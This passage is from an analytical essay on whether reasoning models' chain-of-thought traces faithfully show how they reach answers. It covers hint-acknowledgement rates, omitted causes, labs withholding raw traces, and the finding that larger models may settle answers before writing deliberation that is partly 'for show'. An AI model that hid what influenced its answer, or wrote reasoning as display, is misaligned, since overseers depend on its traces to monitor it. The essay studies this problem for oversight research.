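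Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no readable text could list everything that influenced a network's output. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16, but it hardly rose with k for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

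Their distinction is sound, but this measure supports it only weakly. If each trace independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The model can mention the hint, but a reader who sees one trace still has a 90% chance of not finding out about it. A more telling result is that a hint can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. For example, a hint towards B might lead a model to recall mostly facts that favour B. The trace would then contain real steps towards the answer but leave out why the model took them.

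### Leaving out a cause and suggesting a false one

A trace can omit a hint that influenced the answer, or its conversational form can lead a reader to infer something that was never there, such as a second speaker. Either failure can occur without the other. A model could acknowledge every hint in prose that reads like a discussion, without simulating any speakers. It could also simulate a proposer and a doubter and record their exchange exactly, but fail to mention that a professor's opinion had swayed them both.

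Hint tests compare a trace with a cause that the researchers control, but nobody yet has an independent record of the speakers in a trace. Neither R1's 74.8% nor the 39% is therefore the probability that its "Wait" comes from a doubter. Poor results on hint tests are a reason to be generally cautious about inferring a process from the text, but they don't favour one of the three readings over the others.

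The conversational form isn't really a false report, either. "I used a calculator" is false if the model had no calculator, because it describes the process, whereas "Wait, that can't be right" is about a sum. The text doesn't state that the model contains a second person, so if the model doesn't contain one, the reader has drawn a mistaken inference.

People's accounts of their own reasons can be unreliable too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with whatever reason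 seems plausible, not by observing how they chose. Claude's account of carrying the one is much like this, because it describes a plausible way for somebody to add 36 and 59.

The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its reasoning trace before the answer and uses it to get there. A student's rough working is a closer parallel to the trace, since it can contain the steps that led to a result and still give a poor idea of what went on in the student's head.

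### How far this extends to newer models

Much of the evidence on conversational traces comes from R1 and QwQ-32B, which developers released in 2025 with raw traces open to inspection. As of late 2026, outsiders often can't make the same measurements on leading models. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had solved a well-known open problem in geometry, it released what it called a "rewritten summary" of the chain of thought, which two human experts had produced with another model's help.

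Counting voices in such a summary would mostly measure the summarizer's style. A summarizer can remove every "Wait" from a trace, or turn a terse search into a story with doubts and discoveries, so a summary without conversation isn't evidence that the raw trace had none. The final answer can't substitute for the trace either. By a rough keyword count, Young's 12 models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

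The open models differ considerably. In Young's tests, gpt-oss-120b produced traces with a median length of 951 tokens, a quarter of the length of those from the small OLMo-3-7B, but it acknowledged hints more often (84.9% against 56.9%). Short traces are therefore not necessarily less faithful. Newer models also scored higher than older ones in the same family. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reached 89.9%, compared with 74.8% for R1, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for QwQ-32B. These are single comparisons within two families, scored by one judge, so they are weak evidence about how the next model will behave.

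Greater ability may instead make the text weaker evidence. Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with its distilled versions on MMLU-Redux and found that a probe could read the final answer earlier in larger models. If that trend continues, a stronger model will have chosen its answer to more questions before it starts to write, and more of the deliberation it then writes on those questions will be for show. It may still need the written steps for problems at the edge of its ability. Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine, including critics of the models, accepted that negative findings about small open models may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

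The underdetermination argument applies to newer models more easily than any of these figures do, because it depends on how developers train a model, not on how often the model writes "Wait". A developer could weaken the argument by rewarding models for describing their own processing accurately, but would first need a way to learn what that processing was without relying on the trace.
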